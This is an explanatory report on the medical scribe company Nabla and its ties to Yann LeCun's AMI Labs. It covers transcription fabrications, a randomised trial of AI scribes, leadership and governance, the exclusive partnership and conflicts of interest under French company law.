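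Nabla was the main medical company in the story. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using its Whisper-based tool, which had been used for an estimated 7 million visits. However, OpenAI advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings. Raison, Nabla's chief technology officer, said the company had adapted the model to medical language. Nabla said it knew about the problem and was working on it. Healthcare Brew (2024) noted that researchers had already presented a study of the fabrications at an academic conference that year.

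None of the counts came from Nabla's version of Whisper, so how often it invented text is unknown. The design that Stern and Humeau had described might have helped Nabla catch or avoid inventions. Nabla could compare Whisper's transcript with Azure's, and a sentence that appeared in only one of them would stand out. Nabla could also limit its own model to passages in which it detected a medical term. That would exclude the passage about a terror knife but still allow one about hyperactivated antibiotics.

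A more serious criticism was that Nabla erased the audio, for what Raison called "data safety reasons", so nobody could later compare a suspicious transcript with what people had said. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla had a reasonable motive, because recordings of medical visits are highly sensitive and deleted recordings can't leak. But the policy left the doctor's memory as the only check, and Nabla's customers could not audit the software themselves.

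Nabla replied that no model was perfect and that doctors had to edit and approve the notes, but said this requirement could change. If it did, the software would lose its main protection against every kind of error described above. Nabla does not appear to have said publicly since then whether its system still uses Whisper or whether it now keeps recordings. The clearest later evidence about the system's errors comes from a clinical trial that began nine days after the story appeared.

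### The trial in *NEJM AI*

Doctors at UCLA Health, the medical system of the University of California, Los Angeles, carried out one of the first two randomised trials of AI scribes, reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner, Vangala et al., 2025). The trial compared Nabla with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, which comes from Nuance, the buyer of LeBrun's first start-up. The university and the US National Institutes of Health funded it, and Nabla is not listed among the funders.

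The researchers recruited 313 doctors, of whom 238 qualified, representing 14 specialties. They randomly assigned those 238 to Nabla, DAX or a control group that wrote notes as usual. The assignment method kept the groups similar in time spent on notes, level of burnout and number of days seeing patients each week. The trial ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025 and covered about 72,000 visits. Its main outcome was the change in the time doctors spent writing each note.

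Doctors using Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds a note to 3 minutes 49, a reduction of 41 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The control group, which had no scribe, also got faster, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4, so only the difference of 23 seconds can count as Nabla's effect. In the statistical analysis, doctors using Nabla spent 9.5 per cent less time than the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2 per cent), so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 42 seconds a note.

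DAX reduced the time by 1.7 per cent, with an interval from a 9.4 per cent reduction to a 5.9 per cent increase, which is compatible with no effect. The evidence that Nabla is the better product is weaker. An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compared the two directly and put Nabla ahead by 7.8 per cent, with an interval of 0.1 to 15.5 per cent, which only just excludes a tie.

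For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, saving 23 seconds a note adds up to less than eight minutes. Nabla (2023) advertised savings of "as much as two hours of documentation per day" for its partnership with NextGen. Before they had a scribe, the doctors in the trial would have needed only an hour and a half to write 20 notes.

Still, the average may understate what the scribe can do, because doctors in the Nabla group used it in only 29.5 per cent of their 23,653 visits. If the whole benefit came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds per visit. Doctors presumably chose the visits that suited the software, so the figure would not apply to the rest. A larger but non-randomised study at five American academic health centres compared 1,809 clinicians who took up various scribes with nearly 6,800 who did not. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports a saving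 of 16 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, about twice the UCLA result.

The UCLA doctors also answered questionnaires about their work. The Nabla group's score on a general measure of burnout and working conditions, which runs from 10 to 50, improved by 2.7 points relative to the control group. Its scores for mental workload and exhaustion improved too, but the confidence intervals narrowly included zero. The doctors knew whether they had a scribe, which can affect such answers, and Lukac and colleagues say that larger trials need to confirm the findings. The DAX group reported about as much relief, although it saved no measurable time. Rebecca Mishuris, who worked on the five-centre study, told Mass General Brigham that modest time savings were unlikely to explain the whole change in burnout. Doctors may also benefit from looking at the patient instead of a keyboard.

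The doctors reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" with both products, at an average of 2.8 on a five-point scale for Nabla and 2.7 for DAX. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns. There was one mild adverse event. These results are somewhat reassuring about Whisper, because doctors would surely have reported frequent passages of invented violence. But the results rest on doctors' impressions, which exclude any omission or plausible invention they didn't notice. The trial also lasted only two months and took place in a single academic health system.

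Nabla's press release of 4 December 2025, *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians*, reported the time savings correctly but left out the inaccuracies and the adverse event. LeBrun called the result "an encouraging milestone". Three months later, Groll, Raison and Lebrun (2026) wrote in *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* that the research showed consistent benefits "across specialties". The doctors came from 14 specialties, but the paper's abstract gives no separate results for any of them, and with about 80 doctors in each group, each specialty would have averaged only five or six. Still, few young medical AI companies have had a product show a measurable effect in a randomised trial that someone else paid for.

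### Size and competitors

Nabla has grown quickly since the Associated Press story. It counted 100,000 clinicians in July 2026, more than three times as many as in October 2024, and its customers have increased from 40 health systems to 190 health care organisations of all kinds. Named customers include CVS Health, M Health Fairview, the University of Iowa and UCLA Health, the site of the trial. The 40 million visits a year average 400 per clinician, or about two per working day, so many of the clinicians must use the scribe rarely or work few hours, which fits the low take-up at UCLA.

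Nabla had raised $120 million by the end of 2025. The €17 million for the women's clinic, $24 million in early 2024 and a third round of $70 million in 2025 account for about $114 million of it. Some of the money came from people who later also backed AMI.

Abridge, an American rival also founded in 2018, has attracted far more. By June 2026 it had raised about $1.1 billion and investors valued it at $5.3 billion, according to *Abridge wants to be the operating system for medicine* (Lazarus, 2026). Abridge (2026) counted more than 270 large American health systems as customers and expected to handle over 100 million conversations that year, two and a half times Nabla's number. It has ambitions beyond note-taking too, and Nvidia, an investor in AMI, is helping it pursue them. Abridge's scribe has also been tested in a randomised trial, the companion study in *NEJM AI*, according to *AI Scribes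 are not yet productivity tools* by Corti, another competitor.

Microsoft's advantage is that hospitals already buy its software. *Ambient AI Tools*, a personal website by dochobbs that follows the market, reports that more than 100,000 clinicians were using Dragon Copilot, the successor to DAX, each month as of March 2026. Nabla has about the same total number of clinicians, but it has not said how many are active each month.

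Nabla competes with Epic's scribe but also has to connect to Epic's EHR, because a scribe is of little use unless it can put notes into the hospital's records. Nabla is in the same position with Oracle Health, another large EHR company, which Healthcare Dive lists among the competitors along with Amazon. EHR companies can also afford to give their scribes away. In February 2026 athenahealth, one of Nabla's partners, began including its own scribe at no extra charge for all customers of its main product. By dochobbs's estimate, most independent scribes cost between $200 and $600 per clinician per month.

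A 9.5 per cent time saving may not justify that price for long if the alternative is free. Groll and colleagues wrote in their March post that "documentation is only the beginning". They want to sell hospitals software that carries out tasks as well as describing them, and they expect AMI's world models to make this safe enough to attempt.

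## Who runs AMI Labs and who runs Nabla

LeBrun is chief executive of AMI and executive chairman of Nabla, whose plans beyond note-taking depend partly on AMI's research. Since July 2026, each company has had an executive chairman who looks after science and long-term strategy and a chief executive who runs the business.

### The division of work at AMI

As executive chairman, LeCun leads the meetings of the board, which supervises the managers, and also works in the company, which an ordinary chairman does not. *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) describes the split between him and LeBrun as intentional, with LeCun concentrating on research and its long-term direction while LeBrun manages the company from day to day. When LeCun explained this to MIT Technology Review in January, he was pleased with how the two names, which rhyme in French, went together. "It's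 going to be LeCun and LeBrun," he said, in a remark that Entrepreneur Loop's *The 'Maverick' Founder* repeats.

LeCun remains in New York, where he teaches and supervises graduate researchers at New York University. His professorship covers computer science, data science, neural science and electrical engineering, according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). He also supervises research at AMI. Basile Terver, a doctoral student in Paris, works with him there and at Inria, France's national institute for computer science.

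LeBrun works in Paris and has done much of AMI's recruiting. He has said he will put quality before quantity in hiring, and that AMI chose Singapore as its Asian base to find talent and be near future customers.

Laurent Solly, the chief operating officer, was chief of staff to Nicolas Sarkozy, the former French president, and ran the advertising arm of the television company TF1. He then spent 12 years at Meta, where he was vice-president for Europe until December 2025. His job must overlap with LeBrun's, since Becher assigns daily operations to LeBrun and Solly's title also covers operations. The overlap may help LeBrun, who has a second job elsewhere.

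Three people lead the research under LeCun. Saining Xie, the chief science officer, works on how computers learn to represent images and previously worked at Google DeepMind and FAIR. Pascale Fung, the chief research and innovation officer, was a senior director at FAIR and is a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Michael Rabbat, the vice-president for world models, directed FAIR's Montreal laboratory and has spent more than 11 years as a professor at McGill University. In September 2026 he represented AMI on a conference panel about world models, where he said the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing its product plans publicly, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

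It is hard to tell from these titles how the jobs of chief science officer and chief research officer differ, or why a company that makes only world models needs a separate head for them. The roles may be divided largely by location, since Xie is in New York, Fung in Paris and Rabbat in Montreal. Min Lin, who has no such title, heads the Singapore office.

French Tech Journal compiled an organisation chart of 27 people at AMI from public announcements and LinkedIn profiles. The chart is unofficial and probably incomplete, and its reporting lines are guesses. Ten of the 27 work in New York, ten in Paris, four in Singapore and two in Montreal, while LeCun divides his time between Paris and New York. Nine of the ten New Yorkers are researchers or engineers, and the tenth runs LeCun's office. The only researchers in Paris are Fung and three doctoral students. The others there are LeBrun, his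 chief of staff, Solly, and the heads of engineering, computer systems and partnerships. AMI has its headquarters in Paris, but on this evidence its largest group of scientists is in New York, where LeCun teaches, and LeBrun manages them from Paris.

### Why LeCun is not the chief executive

Before his choice of LeBrun became public, LeCun told a journalist his main reason for not being chief executive himself. "I'm a scientist, a visionary," he said in the Financial Times' *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, adding that he was pretty good at guessing which kinds of technology would work. "But I can't be a CEO." As executive chairman, he expected to have the same sort of freedom to do research that he had at Meta.

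"Can't" may be too strong, because LeCun was FAIR's first director. But he left that job to become chief AI scientist, so he had already given up management for research once. FAIR was also easier to manage than a start-up, because it didn't have to raise money or find customers. AMI's chief executive has to do both, and LeCun would have to fit that work around his teaching as a professor.

Investors were backing LeCun's ideas, but they accepted that LeBrun would decide from day to day how to spend their money. LeCun had attracted many of them, and Becher attributes much of their early enthusiasm to his standing as one of the architects of modern AI.

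LeCun chose LeBrun, who had once worked for him, as chief executive. LeBrun was head of engineering at FAIR, where LeCun directed the research. Entrepreneur Loop credits him with leading Meta's AI laboratory in Paris, which would imply more scientific authority than the engineering job carried. AMI's six leaders all came from Meta, and all except Solly had worked at FAIR. They know how to work together, and LeCun does not need to persuade them that world models deserve the effort. The disadvantage is that if the research goes badly, the executives best placed to say so are people who joined because they believed in it.

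### Who has the final say

LeCun and LeBrun have described their roles, but not what happens if they disagree. For example, LeCun might want to spend $50 million on computing for a promising experiment, while LeBrun would rather hire engineers to work with a first industrial customer. In most companies the chief executive draws up the budget and the board approves it, so LeBrun could leave the experiment out, and LeCun, as chairman, could ask the board to put it back. The result would depend on who else sits on the board and how many votes each member has.

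AMI has not made that information public. It also has not published its shareholders' voting rights, which matter because shareholders usually choose the board. The founders and anyone else who held shares before the March 2026 round probably still own more than three quarters of the company, but their individual stakes are not known. LeCun may hold enough to outvote everyone else, or he may need LeBrun's support.

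Sources differ on how many founders AMI Labs has. Nabla's releases name only LeCun, HLTH's *AMI and Nabla Advance ‘World Models’ to Power Agentic Healthcare AI* (2026) names LeCun and LeBrun, and French Tech Journal calls all six leaders co-founders. Companies can choose who gets that title, so it doesn't show how many shares a person has.

According to Wikipedia's *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, LeCun and his colleagues founded AMI Labs, a French company, on 15 December 2025, three days before LeBrun's move became public, and it is a SASU, a simplified joint-stock company with a single shareholder. French law requires a SASU to have a president, who can sign contracts on its behalf. The president can be a person or another company. The French title *président* is translated as both "president" and "chairman", so LeCun's and LeBrun's English titles don't show which of them, if either,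 is the legal president.

AMI has more than a dozen investors, who cannot all directly own shares in a company with one shareholder. Yet the entry still gave the single-shareholder legal form about five months after the founding, when the investors had already announced their funding. Either the entry was out of date, or the investors own a parent company that owns the French one. If there is a parent, its board has the final say, and the president of the French company could have little power over the whole.

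LeCun probably prevails on scientific questions, whatever the terms of the documents, because he would be very hard to replace and his departure would damage the company more than LeBrun's would. LeBrun probably has the most influence over matters that LeCun has said he does not want to handle, such as hiring, contracts and the pace of spending.

### The succession at Nabla

The handover at Nabla took seven months. Nabla wrote in its December 2025 release that Groll, the chief operating officer, would "continue" to lead daily operations while the board "completes" its search for a permanent chief executive. If Nabla chose those words carefully, Groll was already doing much of the daily management under LeBrun, and the search had begun before his departure was public. Nabla did not call Groll interim chief executive, and she kept her existing title throughout.

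Nabla's board supported LeBrun's move to AMI Labs. According to TechCrunch's *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*, the board let him take the job in return for privileged access to AMI's models.

LeBrun seems to have started at AMI in the first two weeks of January 2026. Axios (2026) was calling him "Nabla executive and new AMI CEO" by 14 January, and Healthcare Dive later wrote that he had taken the post "earlier this year".

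It is less clear when LeBrun stopped being Nabla's chief executive. On 10 March, the day AMI announced its funding, Nabla published a post about what the money meant for health care. LeBrun wrote it with two others, and the byline called him "Co-founder & CEO". The post ended by recommending a podcast with "AMI Labs' Alex LeBrun". *The End of the LLM Era* (Pennic, 2026) covered the announcement that day and called him Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist, as HLTH did a day later.

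Nabla's website most likely filled in the byline from an outdated author profile. Alternatively, LeBrun may have formally kept the title until the board found a successor. Healthcare Dive's report that the new chief executive "replaces" LeBrun is consistent with either explanation. The difference would matter legally, because if LeBrun kept the title, he was chief executive of both companies for several months while they were working together under an exclusive agreement.

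The search ended on 21 July 2026, when Nabla appointed Brian Manning. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the appointment took effect immediately, though Manning had evidently already been at the company for some time. In an interview that Nabla (2026) published the next day, he answered a question about his "first few weeks" and mentioned a recent company gathering in Portugal.

Nabla now described LeBrun as executive chairman and chief AI officer. By late October, its leadership page, *Bringing clinicians back to patients*, listed him as executive chairman and, once again, chief AI scientist. The table shows his titles in order.

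| Date | LeBrun's title at Nabla | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Chief executive, to become chairman and chief AI scientist | Nabla, press release |
| 14 January 2026 | "Nabla executive" | Axios |
| 10 March 2026 | Co-founder and chief executive | Groll and colleagues, byline |
| 10 March 2026 | Chairman and chief AI scientist | Pennic |
| 11 March 2026 | Chairman and chief AI scientist | HLTH |
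| 21 July 2026 | Executive chairman and chief AI officer | Nabla, press release |
| 29 October 2026 | Executive chairman and chief AI scientist | Nabla, leadership page |

The change from "scientist" to "officer" and back probably means little. In many companies a chief scientist advises on research and a chief AI officer runs a department, but neither title has a standard definition, and Nabla seems to use them interchangeably.

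The word "executive" in "executive chairman" may be more significant, because Nabla's description of the job also grew. In December, LeBrun was going to guide "the company's long-term technical strategy", which a chairman could do in a few meetings a month. In July, Nabla wrote that he "continues to lead" its long-term AI strategy, model development and product vision. Leading model development means working regularly with a team of engineers. Nabla might have wanted to reassure customers that its best-known founder was still involved. Taken literally, though, the July description means LeBrun had more work at Nabla seven months after he took a full-time job elsewhere.

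### What Manning does and what LeBrun kept

Manning's background is in sales. At Zocdoc, a service for finding doctors, he helped set up the team that sold to large organisations. He then became an early employee of PatientPing, which tells doctors and hospitals when their patients receive care elsewhere, and built its sales operation. Bamboo Health bought PatientPing in 2021, and Manning became president and chief revenue officer of the combined company, whose software helps coordinate care and monitor prescriptions of controlled drugs. Nabla credits him with helping Bamboo reach more than $140 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions. Nabla does not list any earlier job as chief executive for him.

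Nabla has not explained why the board looked outside the company when Groll was already running its operations. The board may have wanted someone with sales experience. Manning said that for many years Nabla was "really only focused on product", and that many rivals depend mainly on sales. He meant this as praise, but it also suggests that Nabla needed to strengthen its sales. Its rivals include Microsoft and Epic, which already have contracts with most large hospitals, and the much better-funded Abridge. Manning described his task as helping to "scale" what Nabla already had.

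The other founders and senior managers kept their jobs. Groll is still in charge of operations, Martin Raison of technology and Laurent Landowski of product. The chief medical officer is Ed Lee, formerly chief information officer of the Permanente Federation, which represents Kaiser Permanente's doctors. Matthew Sakumoto, also a doctor, is chief clinical product officer.

LeBrun's duties overlap with some of theirs. He leads product vision at a company where two executives hold some form of the chief product officer title, and he leads model development at a company with a chief technology officer. This need not cause trouble, since he had already worked with Landowski and Raison at Wit.ai. Manning is the newcomer, and his position is more awkward. A chief executive normally supervises the chief AI officer, but LeBrun, who holds that job, also chairs the board that supervises Manning. If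 Manning wanted to delay an expensive AI project to pay for more salespeople, he would be overruling his own chairman.

LeBrun should at least understand Manning's problem, because he has the same one as chief executive of AMI, where LeCun is both his chairman and the company's most important scientist. At Nabla, LeBrun has roughly the position that LeCun has at AMI, and thinks about the technology while Manning, as chief executive, looks after sales and growth.

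### Two jobs at once

The main objection to the arrangement is that LeBrun may not have enough time for both companies. AMI is very young and has to hire researchers whom richer companies also want, spend a billion dollars sensibly and coordinate laboratories from Montreal to Singapore, a time difference of 12 or 13 hours. Entrepreneur Loop calls AMI LeBrun's "project of a lifetime". Nabla is in a crowded market where its largest competitors are improving their products quickly. Either company could be a full-time job, and neither has said how LeBrun divides his week.

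LeBrun is not the only one at AMI with another job. LeCun is still a professor, and French Tech Journal lists university posts for Xie and Fung, although they may be on leave. Professors often combine university and company work successfully, partly because their students' work can contribute to both. But AMI made LeBrun chief executive so that LeCun would be free for research and teaching, and LeBrun also has Nabla to think about.

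The companies say that other people run Nabla. Groll took over daily operations in December, Manning has been in charge since July, and LeBrun's remaining duties there concern the long term. At AMI, Solly shares the management with LeBrun. Both companies have teams in Paris and New York, so LeBrun can see people from each without much extra travel.

Nabla's growth offers some support for this answer. Its customer count rose from more than 150 in December 2025 to more than 190 in July 2026, while it had no permanent chief executive and LeBrun was setting up AMI. However, the two counts may not cover the same kinds of customer. Hospitals also often take many months to buy software, so some of the contracts signed in spring 2026 probably came from sales work that began while LeBrun was still in charge.

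The answer is also incomplete because LeBrun still has substantial duties at Nabla. Groll and Manning can sign up hospitals without him, but he is responsible for AI strategy and model development, which are supposed to set Nabla apart from cheaper scribes. If he neglects them, the damage will take longer to appear than a fall in sales would.

Manning thinks LeBrun's work at AMI also serves Nabla, which "will benefit greatly" from the research there. This is plausible, because a chief AI scientist at Nabla would want to follow world models closely anyway, and nobody outside AMI could follow them as closely as its chief executive. The two jobs would then take less time together than separately, but holding both would also make it harder for LeBrun to judge impartially what each company owes the other.

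For now the overlap is mostly about strategy, because AMI has no finished model for Nabla to use. Once it does, the demands on LeBrun will increase, because Nabla's engineers will need his help to turn a research system into a medical product at the same time as AMI needs him to offer the technology to factories, robot makers and other customers.

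## The exclusive agreement and the people with interests on both sides

Nabla's claim to AMI's future models comes from the agreement it announced in December 2025. Neither company has published the contract, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from Nabla's original press release and its March 2026 post.

### What each company gets

Nabla gets "first access" to AMI's world model technologies under what Nabla called an "exclusive strategic partnership". It hopes to be the first company to offer hospitals agentic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify. Agentic AI carries out steps such as placing an order. AMI gets LeBrun as chief executive and a first partner whose software doctors already use.

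Exclusive access differs from first access. Suppose AMI finishes a medical model in March 2027. Nabla's rival Abridge could license it that September if Nabla has a six-month head start, but would wait until 2032 if Nabla has exclusive rights for five years. A contract can combine the two, for instance by making a partner's rights exclusive for a limited time, but Nabla has not said whether this one does. In March, Groll and colleagues wrote that Nabla "will gain first access" and that it already "has early access". AMI had no product yet, so early access may have meant little more than talking to its researchers and seeing unfinished work.

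According to Becher, AMI will also publish research and contribute open-source tools while developing other products to license. On 5 October 2026, AMI researchers published H-JEPA, a new version of JEPA, with its code, according to The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory*. Abridge's engineers could study it as easily as Nabla's. Nabla's advantage therefore lies in access to what AMI keeps private, earlier access to the rest, and help from the people who built the technology.

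### Whether Nabla traded its chief executive for access

Becher wrote in February 2026 that Nabla had secured preferential access "in exchange for supporting" LeBrun's move. TechCrunch gave much the same account. The two reports may come from the same source, so they are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

Nabla, by contrast, presented the partnership as the result of LeCun's long-standing confidence in the company, and LeBrun's departure as a "planned, board-supported transition". It announced both in one press release without saying that either was given in exchange for the other. In March, Groll and colleagues attributed the partnership to a "shared belief" about where AI is going. LeBrun's departure may have been less planned than Nabla said. HV Capital's *World Models*, an article by an investor in both companies, describes him as LeCun's first hire and as still busy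 expanding Nabla when the call came.

Trading early access for the support of Nabla's board would have made sense for both sides. Nabla was losing a founder to a company with nothing to sell, and its board needed something to show its investors. A board cannot force a chief executive to stay, but it can often make leaving slow or expensive through a notice period, a non-compete clause or the terms of the executive's shares. The board's support was therefore valuable to AMI, and nobody has reported that AMI gave anything else in return. But LeCun had backed and advised Nabla for years and might have offered it early access anyway.

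The two sides most likely negotiated LeBrun's move and Nabla's access together. It is not known whether the contract makes that access depend on his staying at AMI, so Nabla might keep it or lose it if he left.

### The missing terms

The biggest gap is what "exclusive" covers. The French Tech Journal notes that AMI has since announced a partnership on physical and industrial AI with G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, so AMI can evidently work with others outside health care. Within health care, Nabla's rights might extend only to software for doctors' notes and orders, which would leave AMI free to supply a maker of surgical robots. Or they might cover the whole field, in which case a company known for note-taking would control AMI's access to one of the first markets it wants to enter. The exclusivity might even bind Nabla instead, as a promise not to use anyone else's world models.

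Neither company has said how long the agreement lasts, or whether Nabla would lose its rights if it failed to launch a product or if a competitor bought it. They also haven't disclosed the financial terms, including whether Nabla pays a fee or shares its revenue, and whether either company owns shares in the other.

Patients have most reason to care about data. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, sees the Nabla deal as a model for later ones, in which a partner gets early or exclusive access in return for a real setting to test in, specialised data and a route to customers. This is Sacra's interpretation, and neither company has confirmed that any data will pass to AMI. Any such data could range from counts of how often doctors correct a draft, which reveal little about any patient, to transcripts of visits, which may contain names, diagnoses and accounts of family quarrels.

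Hospitals would have a say in this, because in both Europe and the United States a supplier such as Nabla generally handles patient records on a hospital's behalf and can use them only as the law and its contract with the hospital allow. Removing names and other identifying details gives it more freedom, especially in the United States. Nabla may also have less to offer AMI than Sacra's description implies, because world models learn mainly from video and other sensor data, and in 2024 Nabla was deleting even its audio recordings.

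### Who has an interest in both companies

LeBrun, LeCun and several investors have ties to both companies. Cathay Innovation and HV Capital helped finance Nabla and then co-led AMI's first round. HV Capital invested in Nabla's $70 million round in June 2025, according to Freshfields (2025), the law firm that advised it. AMI was founded six months later. Michael Stothard of firstminute capital, a London fund, wrote that the fund had backed Nabla at the "pre-seed" stage, before the first substantial round, and has now also invested in AMI. The French Tech Journal's *Investor & Team Explorer* adds Julien Codorniou, who met LeBrun about 20 years ago and also invested in Nabla at the pre-seed stage.

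| Person or firm | Interest in AMI | Interest in Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Alex LeBrun | Chief executive | Co-founder and executive chairman |
| Yann LeCun | Founder and executive chairman | Founding investor and long-time adviser |
| Cathay Innovation | Co-led the first round | Investor since its early days |
| HV Capital | Co-led the first round | Investor |
| firstminute capital | Investor | Investor since pre-seed |
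| Julien Codorniou | Investor, personally and as a partner at the fund 20VC | Investor since pre-seed |

None of them has published how much of each company they own, and anyone who owns much more of one than of the other has a reason to favour that company.

### If a rival asked for a licence

Suppose Abridge asks AMI for a licence to use its world models in a scribe. No such request is public, but it would be a natural one, since Abridge has more money than Nabla and similar ambitions beyond note-taking. Assume that the licence would make AMI worth $30 million more, and that losing its head start would make Nabla worth $50 million less. A shareholder's gain or loss in millions of dollars is then:

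(share of AMI × 30) − (share of Nabla × 50)

Someone with 10 per cent of AMI and 2 per cent of Nabla gains $2 million from the licence (3 − 1), while someone with 5 per cent of AMI and 10 per cent of Nabla loses $3.5 million (1.5 − 5). At these prices, a person with shares in both gains from the licence only if their percentage of AMI is more than five thirds of their percentage of Nabla.

LeBrun would be in the hardest position, because as AMI's chief executive he would want a large paying customer, but as Nabla's chairman he would want to keep the technology from a competitor. Outsiders don't know his stakes in the two companies, so they can't tell which decision would make him richer. LeCun founded AMI and was one of several early investors in Nabla, so he probably has much more to gain from AMI's success and would favour the licence. Cathay Innovation's and HV Capital's interests would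 also depend on their stakes in each company, which are unknown.

Other parties' interests are simpler. Brian Manning, Nabla's chief executive, would lose a selling point against a richer rival. Highland Europe, which has invested in Nabla and is not on The French Tech Journal's list of AMI's backers, would lose too. Nvidia could gain on both sides because it owns part of AMI and is developing a model of doctor-patient conversations with Abridge, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accelerates Healthcare AI Race With Transcription Model* (2026).

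If Nabla's rights cover all of health care, AMI, which LeBrun runs, would need a waiver from Nabla's board, which he chairs, before it could grant the licence. Nabla might agree for a fee of, say, $60 million, but at my assumed values AMI would gain only $30 million from the licence and could not cover the fee. If Nabla refused, the two companies together would be $20 million better off than if AMI granted the licence, but AMI's other shareholders would be $30 million worse off.

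Abridge might also hesitate to apply for a licence. The application would normally explain what Abridge wants to build, and the chief executive receiving it leads product vision at Nabla.

### The usual safeguards and the French rules

Companies usually handle such conflicts in stages. The person with interests on both sides first discloses them, including the size of any shareholding. That person then abstains from voting and, ideally, also stays out of the discussion and doesn't see the papers. Directors with no interest in the other company make the decision, sometimes with an outside valuation to check the price. In the Abridge example, AMI could also let Laurent Solly, its chief operating officer, handle the negotiations and keep Abridge's plans from LeBrun.

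This works only if enough uninvolved directors remain. The only AMI director the French Tech Journal names, apart from the chairman, is Dana Settle of Greycroft, a firm with no known stake in Nabla. If the board consisted of LeCun, LeBrun, Settle and one representative each from Cathay Innovation and HV Capital, Settle would have to decide alone.

French law offers only limited protection here. Nabla's *Legal notice* identifies the company as a simplified joint-stock company (SAS) registered in Paris. AMI also began as an SAS, under the name PengyouCo, according to The French Tech Journal. Shareholders in an SAS can write many of their own rules, but Article L. 227-10 of the French Commercial Code requires the auditor, or the president if there is no auditor, to report to them any agreement between the company and its president, another manager or a shareholder with more than 10 per cent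 of the votes. The shareholders then vote on the report.

Shareholders normally vote after the company has signed the agreement. If they reject it, it remains valid, but the person concerned, and possibly the other managers, may have to pay for any harm it causes the company. Routine transactions on normal terms are exempt. When an SAS has only one shareholder, as AMI may have had in December 2025, an entry in the company's register replaces the vote.

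The partnership may fall outside even these rules, because the parties are Nabla and AMI, and neither is a manager of the other. Article L. 227-10 extends to agreements that a manager makes through an intermediary, but it does not mention agreements between two companies that share a manager. The stricter rules for a *société anonyme*, the form that most large listed French companies use, cover such agreements and require the board to approve them in advance. AMI's or Nabla's articles of association may contain a similar rule.

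A shareholder vote might not be much of a check at AMI anyway. Article L. 227-10 does not stop shareholders from voting on agreements in which they have an interest, and some AMI shares carry extra votes. In December 2025 the company divided its million shares into ordinary shares and preference shares, with ten votes for each preference share, The French Tech Journal reports. If one person held all the preference shares, and these made up just over one eleventh of the total, that person would have a majority of the votes. It is not clear who owns the preference shares or whether the terms changed when the investors arrived. However, The French Tech Journal's *AMI* (2026), based on the company's filings, found that the founders had kept strong control while investors received standard protections.

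Managers of an SAS also owe it a duty of loyalty, and French criminal law punishes those who knowingly use its assets against its interests to favour another company in which they have a stake. Nothing public suggests that anyone at AMI or Nabla has done so. These laws deal with serious abuse and would help little in deciding whether a six-month head start was a fair exchange for a chief executive.

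Neither company has publicly described its safeguards. Nabla has disclosed the main facts, including LeBrun's two jobs and LeCun's early investment, but it has not said whether LeBrun abstained when its board supported the move, or who approved the partnership for AMI. Both companies may have careful private rules. Shareholders can ask to see them, but a hospital or a rival scribe company has to trust them without seeing them.

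### The case for shared owners

The same connections probably made the partnership possible. In December 2025 AMI could not demonstrate a product, promise a delivery date or say what its technology would cost. A company with no ties to AMI would have wanted all three in the contract, and negotiating them could have taken months. LeCun and LeBrun had worked together at Facebook, and LeBrun knew what Nabla's customers needed.

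Shared investors also have less reason to fight over how to divide the gains. If Nabla spends money on testing an unfinished model and AMI gets most of the benefit, Cathay Innovation still profits through its AMI shares. Denis Barrier, Cathay Innovation's chief executive, described the first discussion of AMI as "a conversation between partners who have developed deep trust over time" in Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026).

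This is a good argument for starting the partnership, when both companies have more to learn than money to divide. It becomes weaker once AMI has a model that other health companies would pay for, because charging Nabla a low price would then cost AMI significant revenue. It also offers little to investors who own shares in only one of the companies, who have to hope that people with shares in both will treat them fairly.

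### What Nabla has released since the agreement

Two of Nabla's releases show how much of the partnership has reached doctors so far. In July 2026 it launched Nabla Dictation for Mac, which turns a doctor's speech into text on the doctor's own computer. Pennic (2026), in *Nabla Launches On-Device Clinical Dictation App Native to macOS*, explains that Nabla converted medical speech models, developed in-house over several years, to run on Apple's chips. The software detects speech, transcribes it and corrects the medical vocabulary without sending the audio to a server. The text appears wherever the doctor has placed the cursor, including in Epic's EHR.

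This is useful engineering, and keeping the audio on the computer is good for privacy. But the speech models come from Nabla, and the tools for running them on a Mac come from Apple. The task is also to recognise words someone has already spoken, which does not require predicting how a patient's condition will change.

On 15 October Nabla (2026) announced a link with OpenEvidence, whose AI answers doctors' clinical questions. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported that a month before the announcement OpenEvidence had introduced three models of its own for US clinicians, and that its Darwin model had become the first to score 100 per cent on MedQA, a test made from medical exam questions. Nabla did not need a world model to connect its assistant to this service. The link suggests that Nabla's agreement with AMI leaves it free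 to use other companies' AI, at least for looking up medical evidence.

No released Nabla product is known to use AMI's technology. AMI's published work in October was still research, mostly on robots and simulated tasks. H-JEPA, for example, raised the success rate in a simulated maze from 18 to 73 per cent by planning at three levels, with the higher levels setting intermediate goals for the lower ones. Nabla is unlikely to be able to use that in a doctor's office yet, but the partnership is not late by LeBrun's estimate. Becher quoted him in February 2026 as expecting "about one year to get the first things we can use in the product".

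## The technical case for world models in health care

The medical case for world models rests for now on LeBrun's and LeCun's arguments and on research prototypes.

### The argument against relying on language models

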